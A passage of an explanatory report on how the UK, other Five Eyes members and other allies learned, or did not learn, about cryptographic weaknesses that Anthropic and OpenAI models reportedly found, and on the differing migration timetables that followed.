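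Two days later, the companies addressed one of the questions Whitehouse had declined to answer. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and that the post-quantum standards American agencies recommend were not affected. The companies did not identify the cryptography at risk. Whitehouse's reported remarks and the companies' reported statement do not show whether UK AISI had access to these models or heard about the weaknesses directly from the companies.

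A British official who is warned that a cryptographic algorithm is weak can start replacing it, but still does not know how much help the model needed to find the weakness, what it cost to run, or whether it could also break into a company's network. UK AISI could investigate those questions if it had the model.

The NSA decides what to tell its partners, so Washington can close this route without asking any company. The restrictions Reuters reported could also narrow the direct route from developers, because they might require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. A researcher at OpenAI who found another weakness might then be barred from telling British testers about it, and Britain would have to wait for the NSA to share it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said such work needed "a new level of closeness" between companies and the government, and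 that this was for the US government to decide. Modern Robotics, which relays both reports, notes that nobody had confirmed the restrictions as policy.

Whitehouse's account covers only Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand could have received the same warning through the Five Eyes, but his remarks do not establish that they did. Allies outside that group may have had their own arrangements with Washington, which could also be secret.

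An official in Seoul or Paris without one had only the public warnings, which were enough to justify moving to post-quantum cryptography but not to decide which systems to replace first. British companies were in much the same position because their government had not named the algorithms either, though it could quietly protect its own systems.

The timetables gave outsiders another clue. Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate". Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what their models found, plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can move faster than a country, but a government without access to the classified findings would still have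 reason to treat 2030 as too late for its most sensitive systems.
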